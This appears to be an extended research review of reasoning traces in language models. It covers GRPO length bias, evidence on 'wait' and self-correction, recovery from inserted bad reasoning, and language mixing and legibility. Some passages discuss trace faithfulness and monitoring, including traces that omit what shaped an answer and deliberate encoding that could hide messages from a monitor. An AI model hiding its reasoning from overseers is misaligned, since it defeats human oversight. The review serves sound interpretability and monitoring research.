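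Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe could predict R1's answers to MMLU questions early in the trace. On the same questions, the probe started near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may need to reason through questions that a large one can answer from memory, so experiments on small distilled models could overstate how much R1 needs its trace on easy questions. *AdaptThink* (2025) likewise reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B benefited notably from its trace only on challenging problems.

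A question can also be hard without needing many steps. Among the MMLU subjects that Jia and Mu tested, inserted errors misled Gemma most often on global facts (53.7%) and least often on high-school psychology (7.5%). Recalling a fact rarely takes a long calculation. Gemma's own answer was probably uncertain, so a confident false statement could change it. In that case, the text influenced the answer as a stated fact rather than as a step in the reasoning. A corruption test alone can't distinguish these two roles.

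### The argument that reasoning is latent

Wang compares three explanations of why reasoning traces help. The reasoning may take place in the visible text, it may take place in the hidden states and be only partly reported in the text, or the extra computation may help regardless of its form. Wang favours hidden states as the default explanation, for four main reasons.

Traces often leave out or misrepresent what influenced the answer. This shows that they are incomplete explanations of the answer, but not that they play no part in causing it, since the transplanted traces omitted the hint and still carried its effect.

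Activations can also reveal an answer before the text does, which is well supported for easy questions. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, though, the activation probe and the text improved together. An answer that a probe can read from the activations also may not be one that the model has settled on.

Changing hidden states can improve reasoning without a longer trace, and developers can train models to reason in hidden states alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that rotating a single hidden state per question let a model answer with far fewer tokens. But the researchers derived each rotation from reasoning the model had already written for that question. Text can affect a model's answer only through hidden states, so evidence that hidden states affect the answer doesn't rule out an effect from the text.

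Wang argues that extra computation can't be the whole explanation either. Meaningless filler tokens help on some tasks, which suggests that content sometimes doesn't matter, but extra computation alone doesn't explain why particular hidden states predict and change the answer. This is a fair objection, though it leaves open whether the model reached those states by writing and reading meaningful text.

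Wang also compared the three kinds of intervention at equal computing budgets. Changing hidden states worked best on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, beating the next best method by 1.9 points. Changing the text worked best by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, which Wang set up so that success depended on a written search plan. Extra computation worked best on MATH, by 3.4 points. No method was clearly best on code problems.

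Wang's default of studying hidden states depends heavily on treating GSM8K as the ordinary case. Gemma-2-9B almost always recovered from a corrupted step on GSM8K, so one would least expect the text to matter on that benchmark. The results support studying hidden states for easy questions more than for reasoning in general. Wang accepts that a trace is most useful to a monitor when harmful behaviour requires explicit step-by-step computation.

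## Self-correction: whether reinforcement learning creates it

A model corrects itself when it goes back over an earlier step, finds a mistake and fixes it. It can write "wait" without doing this, either because it re-examines nothing or because the step it re-examines was already right. Researchers have mostly counted words like "wait" because a program can do that easily, and DeepSeek's claim that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to reflect relies heavily on such counts.

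### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek merged three people's suggestions into a list of ten words that signal reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the cap on response length.

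DeepSeek illustrates the change with an intermediate version of R1-Zero solving an equation with nested square roots. The model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step, and squares both sides of the equation, as it did at the start. The printed excerpt stops before the answer, so it shows the model writing a revision marker and re-examining its work, but not correcting a wrong answer.

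The count of ten words is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented*, DeepSeek did not adjust it for response length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that on 500 maths questions, correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If responses to DeepSeek's training questions grew by a similar factor, the ten words became no more frequent per page. Length can't explain the rise of "wait", though, because that word was almost absent at first.

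### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Qwen2.5 base models check their own work before any reinforcement learning. To test whether DeepSeek's base model does the same, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 500 questions with R1-Zero's prompt template, sampling eight responses to each. They counted a response as reflective only if a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini both classified it that way. They searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" but left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives.

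The base model reflected fairly often. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula. In another, it wrote "Aha!" before applying a trigonometric identity but didn't revise anything, so the word by itself is not good evidence of self-correction.

Each family of models also had its own vocabulary. Llama models often wrote "think again", while the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate", which was common in Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues suspect these differences come from the text each developer used for the original training.

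R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning amplified the behaviour. To test whether reflection went with better answers, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of a set of questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

This is only weak evidence that reflection is useless. A model may reflect more when it is already having difficulty, in which case reflection could help and still be associated with lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection might help during training by leading the model to solutions it would otherwise miss. The comparison does show that a reader can't treat reflection in an R1-Zero trace as a sign that the answer is right.

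### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Many readers took R1-Zero's growing responses as a sign that it was learning to check its work. Liu and colleagues offer a duller explanation for part of the growth. In the standard form of GRPO, the training step averages over the tokens in each response, so a response's advantage A_i is divided by its length |o_i|:

weight per token = A_i / |o_i|

In the earlier example, 4 of 16 responses are right, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The table compares responses of 500 and 5,000 tokens.

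| Response | Advantage | Tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | −0.58 | 500 | −0.00116 |
| Wrong, long | −0.58 | 5,000 | −0.000116 |
| Right, short | +1.73 | 500 | +0.00346 |
| Right, long | +1.73 | 5,000 | +0.000346 |

When one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, training lowers the probability of each token in the shorter answer ten times as strongly. It therefore favours long answers when the model can't solve a question. Among right answers it favours short ones, but most answers to hard questions are wrong.

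Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards introduces a second bias, towards questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Without this division, a single right answer in 16 would have an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.87, and if four of the 16 were right, each would have an advantage of 0.75 instead of 1.73.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, called the result Dr. GRPO, and compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses grew along with the reward under both algorithms at first, but after the reward began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. The problem also appeared in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, which divided by response length although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. Two of them came from early reproductions of R1-Zero.

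How much this affected R1-Zero is uncertain. The GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and doesn't divide by the response's length. DeepSeek may have simplified the formula for print or trained without the division.

A later experiment also had the opposite result. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero-RL to base models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. On the smaller model, dividing by response length kept responses at a constant length, while giving every token equal weight made them longer. Dr. GRPO uses essentially the same equal weighting, but in its experiment this restrained length. The two experiments differ in model size and in how they limit each update, and neither isolates the cause.

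Both still undermine the idea that longer responses mean more careful checking. Tang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. When they raised the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, average response length nearly doubled, with little increase in reward.

### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues tracked how often open models used the word "wait" over the course of training. They sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from 120 finished models, and from intermediate checkpoints where developers had released them, and counted occurrences per 1,000 tokens. They treated a rate below 0.05 as near absence.

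Eighteen zero-RL runs started from base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across these runs, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of them. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place. Kou and colleagues excluded released models whose published accuracy they couldn't come close to reproducing. Including those models would make the result 22 of 23.

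| Model | Training stage | MATH-500 before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
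| Olmo 3 7B | mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | 90.0% → 91.0% | 3.86 → 4.52 |

The accuracy gains probably overstate how much reasoning these runs added. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% on MATH-500 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, by dropping the prompt template, although they sampled its answers differently. Much of that model's 59-point gain may therefore come from learning to handle the prompt, which wouldn't require any self-correction.

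The one exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it about once in 3,400, mostly in genuine self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same recipe left the word's frequency just under the threshold in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base. So did Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run on the 4-billion-parameter base, after a brief rise. They suspect that the smaller base had already learned to self-correct from its training data but did so too rarely to measure, since Alibaba describes a training stage with extra reasoning and synthetic text. Alibaba hasn't said whether that text included reasoning traces.

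In Olmo 3, "wait" was nearly absent throughout the first stage of base training and appeared in mid-training, the later stage to which Ai2 had added reasoning traces. This timing is consistent with the traces having introduced the word, but it doesn't show which documents were responsible. Fine-tuning on traces also introduced "wait" in 13 of 14 models whose base versions lacked it. The other model began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

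Reinforcement learning then increased the self-correction language that the model had picked up in mid-training. In Ai2's zero-RL run, the frequency of "wait" rose from about 5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17, then fell to about 12. The model also used the word differently. On one problem that both the base and trained models solved, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times, for instance in "Wait, is that correct?" The trained model wrote it 36 times in a slightly longer response, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

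The increase depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same Olmo 3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and "wait" became slightly less common. Ai2's recipe had raised the word's frequency by more than half over the same number of steps.

In another experiment, Kou and colleagues added the word "Wait" to a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait," until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, then trained it with GRPO. After 400 steps, the word did not appear once in about 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word disappeared just as completely when they raised the limit on response length, so the model probably didn't drop it merely by learning to be brief. Under the original limit, nearly half of the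 fine-tuned model's responses had run too long and earned no reward, which could have encouraged shorter responses. In these solutions "Wait," was only a way to start a sentence, so the model could drop it without losing accuracy.

All of these runs used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle what happened in R1-Zero, which is about 20 times larger. The word "wait" was nearly absent from R1-Zero's output at first and later became common, a pattern more like General-Reasoner's than those of the other 17 runs. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already write "Wait, I'm overthinking", so reinforcement learning probably made a rare habit common. The Qwen2.5 base models behind most of these runs reflect in other words, so output without "wait" can still contain reflection.

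### Testing whether "wait" responds to errors

A revision marker is informative if it appears more often after a mistake than after a correct step. Kou and colleagues tested this by copying the opening steps of a correct solution and adding one arithmetic error to the copy. They had the model continue from both versions and checked whether a marker appeared within two sentences. A marker after the error is a hit, and one after the correct version is a false alarm.

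Before reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps. After Ai2's zero-RL run, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Kou and colleagues summarise each pair with a standard measure from signal detection:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means the word is as common after correct steps as after errors. Reinforcement learning raised d′ from 0.77 to 1.29, making "wait" a better detector of errors. This contradicted Kou and colleagues' preregistered prediction that the word would lose its connection to errors as it became more common.

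The trained model also writes "wait" more readily than the base model, and readers of the trace would still find most "waits" after correct steps. If one step in ten contained an error, about 24% of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with about 21% of the base model's.

Some evidence suggests that the model re-examined more of its steps, as well as writing the word more often. Ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 60 sentences without knowing which checkpoint each came from. The share they labelled as revising something rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% at the end of the run. The sample is small and comes from a single training run, but these labels measure re-examination more directly than a word count does. Labels from one of two language models given the same task showed the opposite trend, a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, so studies that rely on a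 single model to label reflection may have the direction of change wrong.

The injected-error test stops two sentences after the error. It shows whether the model reacts, not whether it goes on to fix the mistake.

### Whether models recover from bad reasoning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested recovery directly. They placed a bad passage at the start of a model's trace, left the trace open so that the model could continue, and checked whether it still got the right answer. They used five R1 distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions from maths, science and coding benchmarks. The passages were of four kinds:

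- rambling with no content, such as "Let me break this down step by step" with nothing after it
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the right question, written by the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model

In a separate test, the models judged whether each passage was at all useful. The larger models were almost perfect at spotting reasoning about an unrelated question, but much worse at spotting wrong solutions. They were also worse at spotting wrong solutions than at solving the questions themselves.

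The models were better at recognising bad passages than at recovering from them. All four kinds of bad passage lowered accuracy, by up to 92% relative to its original level. Larger models recovered no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The same pattern appeared in two other families of reasoning models. Training by imitation alone doesn't explain it, because LG had trained one of those families, EXAONE Deep, with reinforcement learning.

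They also read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after these short unrelated passages. In 28, the model continued with the wrong topic. Yet 29 of the 30 contained at least one "aha moment", in which the model questioned some detail of the reasoning but did not identify that it was answering the wrong question. A program that counted revision markers would have recorded self-correction in nearly all of these failures. In 16 of 30 successes, the model did identify that it had drifted to another question.

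Prompting the models to reconsider helped only partly. Telling them in advance to look for mistakes changed almost nothing. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for wrong solutions and for complete passages about an altered question. But the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy in those cases.

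This setting is harsher than ordinary use. The models did not write these passages, and models often treat text from elsewhere differently from their own, as Macar and colleagues found when they inserted sentences by hand. A complete passage also ends with a final answer, where a model would naturally stop. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that studying a model's own mistakes would be closer to ordinary use, but finding every mistake in a natural trace is difficult. Their results are good evidence that distilled models lack a general ability to notice when their reasoning has gone wrong, but weaker evidence about how often R1 corrects its own mistakes.

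Much of the reconsidering in natural traces seems to change little. Kou and colleagues cite *First Try Matters* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that what models write after reaching a first answer mostly confirms it. They also cite *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025), in which preventing models from writing markers like "Wait" reduced accuracy only slightly. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that some self-checks are decorative. A check that confirms a right answer isn't necessarily wasted, though, since nobody can know in advance which answers need checking.

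R1 tends to return to formulations it has already tried. Marjanović and colleagues call this "rumination" and argue that it keeps the model from exploring new ones. DeepSeek also acknowledges that R1 still overthinks simple questions. A trace that goes over the same approach four times contains plenty of revision markers and re-examination, but may be no more likely to reach the right answer than one that goes over it once.

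### New ability or better use of an old one

The argument about "wait" is part of a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model abilities its base model lacked or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that the training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

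Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If training only makes a model more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for a very large k stays roughly the same, because the base model could already produce the right answer given enough samples. If training adds new abilities, both should rise.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues used Yue and colleagues' method with k set to 1,024. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that reinforcement learning first gives the model new ways of reasoning and later sharpens its use of them.

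The sharpening phase is well supported, but "discovery" may claim too much. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@1024 = 1 − (1 − p)^1024

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@1024 of about 10%. If training makes success ten times as likely, at once in 1,000, pass@1024 rises to about 64%. The early rise could therefore come entirely from solutions that the base model already produced, though very rarely. Tang and colleagues seem to accept something close to this, since they describe the new patterns as "dormant" in the base model and write that reinforcement learning can't go beyond what the original training supplied. Their position is closer to Yue and colleagues' than the word "discovery" suggests.

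Liu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Reinforcement learning raised the plain Llama-3.2-3B base model's average score on five maths tests only from 3.3% to 6.8%. With further training on mathematical text beforehand, the score rose from 6.0% to 14.8%, and when that training also included questions joined to their answers, it rose from 0.1% to 20.7%. This last version scored lowest of the three before reinforcement learning and highest afterwards, so a base model's score can be a poor guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning. In another experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school problems nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder tests. The easy problems can hardly have taught it advanced mathematics, so the training must have made it better at using what it already knew.

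Model size may also matter. Tang and colleagues had to add a specially designed reward to get their 104-billion-parameter model to check its own work, but report that their trillion-parameter model started doing so without one. They take this as evidence that scale makes such rewards unnecessary. But a larger base model will also have absorbed more examples of people checking their work, so the result fits equally well with reinforcement learning amplifying a habit the model already had. The larger model's traces include "brain fart" and "nailed it", which Tang and colleagues attribute to internet forums in its training data. Also, only the first stage of its training was zero-RL. They then fine-tuned the base model on selected traces from which they had removed repeated checks, so the finished model's checking habits partly reflect that editing.

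Outsiders could run the same comparison on the models the argument began with, since the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero are public. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in one year's AIME and 10,000 tokens per attempt, a model would generate about 307 million tokens, costing about $670 at the price DeepSeek charged for R1. The results would show which problems became solvable within 1,024 attempts, although a base model that failed all of them might still solve the problem if given 5,000.

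## Language mixing and unreadable reasoning

The tests described so far depend on someone being able to read the trace, which is not always possible. R1-Zero, for example, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace.

Language mixing means a reasoning trace contains a language other than the prompt's. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview worked through a geometry problem in Chinese but used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. A reader who knows both languages can follow this easily, and others can use a translation program.

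Garbled text, private shorthand and deliberate encoding can resemble language mixing but are harder to fix. Garbled text has no meaning an outside reader can recover. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* reproduces a trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 with lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Private shorthand uses real words in senses a reader has to learn, as with some hard-to-read terms in OpenAI's o3. The same paper gives an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Deliberate encoding hides a message in text that seems to be about something else, so a monitor might not detect that there is anything to decode. Language mixing by itself is not evidence of encoding, since the foreign words can keep their ordinary meanings.

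### Why answer-only rewards let language drift

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) points out that a model rewarded only for correct answers has no incentive to reason intelligibly. If traces that mix languages succeed slightly more often, GRPO will make mixing more common, although nobody chose to reward it. DeepSeek's weak drift penalty only partly counteracts this.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* gives this argument a mathematical form. It defines drift as the average difference between what people would write in response to a prompt and what the model writes:

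drift = average over prompts of D_KL[ human text ‖ model text ]

D_KL is the divergence Bogdan and colleagues used to measure a sentence's importance. Here, "text" includes the trace and the answer. The paper proves that drift can grow without limit during reinforcement learning while the reward never falls. In fine-tuning, drift has a fixed limit because the model has to keep matching its examples.

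This proof shows only that drift is possible. Another theorem in the paper shows that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. The paper takes this as a sign that developers can't keep traces readable without losing performance.

The theorem doesn't establish that, because its definition of drift includes the answer. A model that wrote ordinary English and always answered correctly would count as infinitely far from people, who sometimes answer incorrectly. The paper argues in response that humanlike reasoning leads to wrong answers on problems most people fail, so a model that reasoned this way and still answered correctly would have changed what the words mean. But a model could also find a new argument and write it in plain English.

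The paper's experiments give more detail on when drift occurs. They trained each of three base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on a set of school maths problems, both by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on worked solutions. Three other small models then read part of each trace, without the question, and predicted its final answer.

For the Llama and Gemma models, which could rarely solve the problems before training, traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than traces from fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could already solve many of them, there was almost no difference. Copies of the same Llama or Gemma model trained in separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following each other's traces than fine-tuned copies did, so each run seems to have changed the traces in a different way.

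The paper concludes that drift comes from learning tasks that are new to the model. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only three small models and one dataset. The models used to read the traces also have at most about a billion parameters, so they may fail to follow a trace that a person would find clear.

### DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek's remedy was to reward R1 for keeping its trace in one language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward is the share of words that belong to the target language:

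language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If a trace for an English question has 200 words and 180 of them are English, the language reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward. The table shows the calculation for a group of four responses, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It leaves out the format score, which would usually be the same for all four.

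| Response | Accuracy reward | Language reward | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all English | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.11 |
| Right, 80% English | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.78 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.54 |
| Wrong, 50% English | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.36 |

Correctness matters most here, since both right answers have positive advantages. But when every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only in language. If 15 of 16 right responses are entirely in English and the other is 10% Chinese, the mixed response gets an advantage of −3.87, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. That is as large as the +3.87 for a single right answer among 15 wrong ones. The mixed response would get the same advantage if only 1% of its words were Chinese. A small language reward can therefore put strong pressure on the trace when questions are easy.

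DeepSeek tested the reward by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency stayed stable, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower.

This result is weak evidence that mixing languages helps models reason, though later papers often cite it as such. The loss was slight and limited to coding in one small model. Coding may also be a special case, because programs are full of English words, which could put reasoning in another language at a disadvantage.

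### Mixing English and Chinese

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for the training stage at which mixing appears. They gave models the MATH-500 problems in English and Chinese, removed formulas from the responses, and counted language switches. Reasoning models almost never switched to Chinese when the prompt was in English. The table shows results for Chinese prompts.

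| Model | Type | Responses with a switch | Switches per response | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | base | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | ordinary assistant | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | reasoning | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary assistant | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | reasoning, zero-RL | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
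| R1 | reasoning | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards triggers mixing. The Qwen models fit this well, but R1-Zero doesn't. It should be the clearest case, yet it switched languages in barely more responses than DeepSeek-V3 and in far fewer than R1, even though R1 was trained with a language-consistency reward. Li and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero may have mixed so little because their sampling method always picks the most probable token. The comparison with R1 also depends on how mixing is measured. R1-Zero switched less often than R1 but stayed in English for longer, so a larger share of its text was in English.

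Li and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model through further reinforcement learning on maths. The share of mixed-language responses rose from 25% to 100% over 1,800 steps. At the first four checkpoints, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced them. Li and colleagues call this advantage consistent, but single-language responses scored higher at the fifth checkpoint, 0.611 to 0.555. The samples were probably small, since every percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 64. The initial 25% is also puzzling, because these prompts were in English, and the two larger distilled models in the main comparison never switched languages on English prompts.

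To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from generating tokens in the unwanted language. On the Chinese version of MATH-500, limiting the model to Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6%. On 118 questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself disrupt a model, so the 5.6 points may overstate how much mixing helps.

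They then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a language switch would help. To label the training data, they generated the rest of a response with and without a switch at the same point and compared the answers. While the model was writing, they used the probe to block switches it classified as harmful and force ones it classified as helpful.

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions across five random splits of the data. Each Gaokao test set had about 24 questions, so the 2.92-point gain is less than one extra correct answer per test set.

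### Which languages and tasks produce mixing

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, covered more languages. They used logic puzzles in six languages, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and MMLU questions in 15. A program identified the language of each line in a trace, and they calculated the entropy of the result:

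H = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the share of lines in each language. A trace in one language has an entropy of zero, and one with 90% of its lines in one language and 10% in another has an entropy of about 0.33, using natural logarithms. Entropy doesn't show whether the trace is in the same language as the prompt, since a trace entirely in English scores zero even if the question was in Arabic.

Models mostly kept to the prompt's language when it was English or Chinese. With Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese prompts, they mixed languages more, usually adding English or Chinese. R1's entropy on the puzzles was 0.02 for English prompts and 0.48 for French, so the language reward had not eliminated mixing. The final answers mostly stayed in the prompt's language, so a user who saw only those would usually not notice the mixing.

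Harder tasks also produced more mixing. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary maths to 0.32 on high-school maths and 0.39 on college maths. Science and maths subjects had higher entropy than the humanities, although some of that difference may come from the language detector, which can easily mislabel lines that are mostly symbols.

Three distilled models mixed languages more than the models DeepSeek had made them from. Average entropy on the puzzles was 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.23 for its distilled version. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning triggers mixing, because the distilled models learned only by imitation, from reasoning examples that DeepSeek had filtered to remove mixed-language traces. Wang and colleagues suspect that those examples were mostly in English and Chinese, which would have taught the models to rely on these languages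 whatever the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also restricted which scripts three distilled models could use in their traces. They restricted scripts rather than languages because languages such as English and French share tokens, while different scripts don't. For Hindi puzzles, limiting the trace to Latin script raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%. Arabic and Japanese puzzles also benefited from Latin or Chinese script, and requiring the prompt's own script gave the worst results. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, the native script did about as well as no restriction, and a foreign script did worse.

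To see whether this preference exists inside the models, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the activations at an intermediate layer and calculates which token the model would produce if that layer were the last. On Hindi prompts, the top token in R1-Distill-Llama-70B was usually in Latin script until the final layers, where Hindi script appeared. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the traces.

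The correlations between the two were high, from 0.72 to nearly 1, but each is based on only seven difficulty levels. Any two things that rise with difficulty would be correlated in this comparison. The result fits the idea that mixing reflects the model's internal processing but doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Deliberate strategy or training data

Li and colleagues call language mixing "a deliberate strategy that LLMs adopt to improve complex reasoning". DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's mixing to its base model's training on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese.

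If a model switched languages strategically, most of its switches should help. Li and colleagues labelled 2,670 possible switches in responses to the Gaokao questions, including some they had forced. About 76% made no difference to whether the answer was right, 14% helped and 10% hurt. QwQ-32B-Preview also kept switching to English on these questions, although it did better when it couldn't.

A tendency to default to English would explain both this and the MATH-500 result. Li and colleagues note that Gaokao-style questions probably appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, so English would be less useful for them. Wang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Allowing a model both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one, so the benefit seems to come from using a language the model is good at rather than from alternating between two.

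*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to switch languages while reasoning. The experiments used GRPO, with rewards only for correct answers, to train three small models on school maths problems in five languages. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on Ukrainian problems, its accuracy rose by 17 points to 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning traces fell from about 83% to 0.3%, and nearly all the rest were English. When trained on Chinese or Japanese problems, the same model kept to those languages, which are more common in training data.

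The difficulty of the training problems also affected which language the model used. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 94% of its words in Korean after training on the Korean school problems. Adding harder problems to the training lowered that share to 14.5%.

How common a language is doesn't fully explain whether a model stops reasoning in it. Llama abandoned Ukrainian but kept Thai, while Qwen did the reverse. Plausibly, a model occasionally tries English during training and gets more answers right, so GRPO reinforces the switch. Whether this happens in a particular run would then depend partly on chance.

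Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied a much wider range of models and languages, collecting 14,000 traces from 17 models prompted in 23 languages. Most prompts produced mostly English traces, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often produced mostly Chinese ones. Models commonly switched languages to translate part of the question or quote it in the original.

Lin and Jurgens found that reasoning traces were more likely to reach the right answer when the switched words had the correct meaning, after adjusting for the model, the language and the difficulty of the question. How natural the switching sounded made no significant difference, and unpredictable switching was associated with wrong answers. Some kinds of mixing therefore seem useful and others seem to be noise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models mix languages as a general strategy.

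"Strategy" is a reasonable word if it means only that training reinforces whichever language earns more reward. None of these experiments shows that the model deliberates about which language to use.

### Legibility in newer open models

Legibility is harder to measure than the number of foreign words in a response. *CLORE* (2026) uses three commercial models to each estimate what percentage of a response is "illegible or task-irrelevant". This category includes corrupted text and garbled multilingual passages, but also readable digressions. A lower score could therefore mean that a trace is clearer or only that it stays on topic.

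In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a weaker model could use a reasoning trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave one of two small models the beginning of a correct trace, had it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer portions. A trace's score is the small model's average accuracy over all portions.

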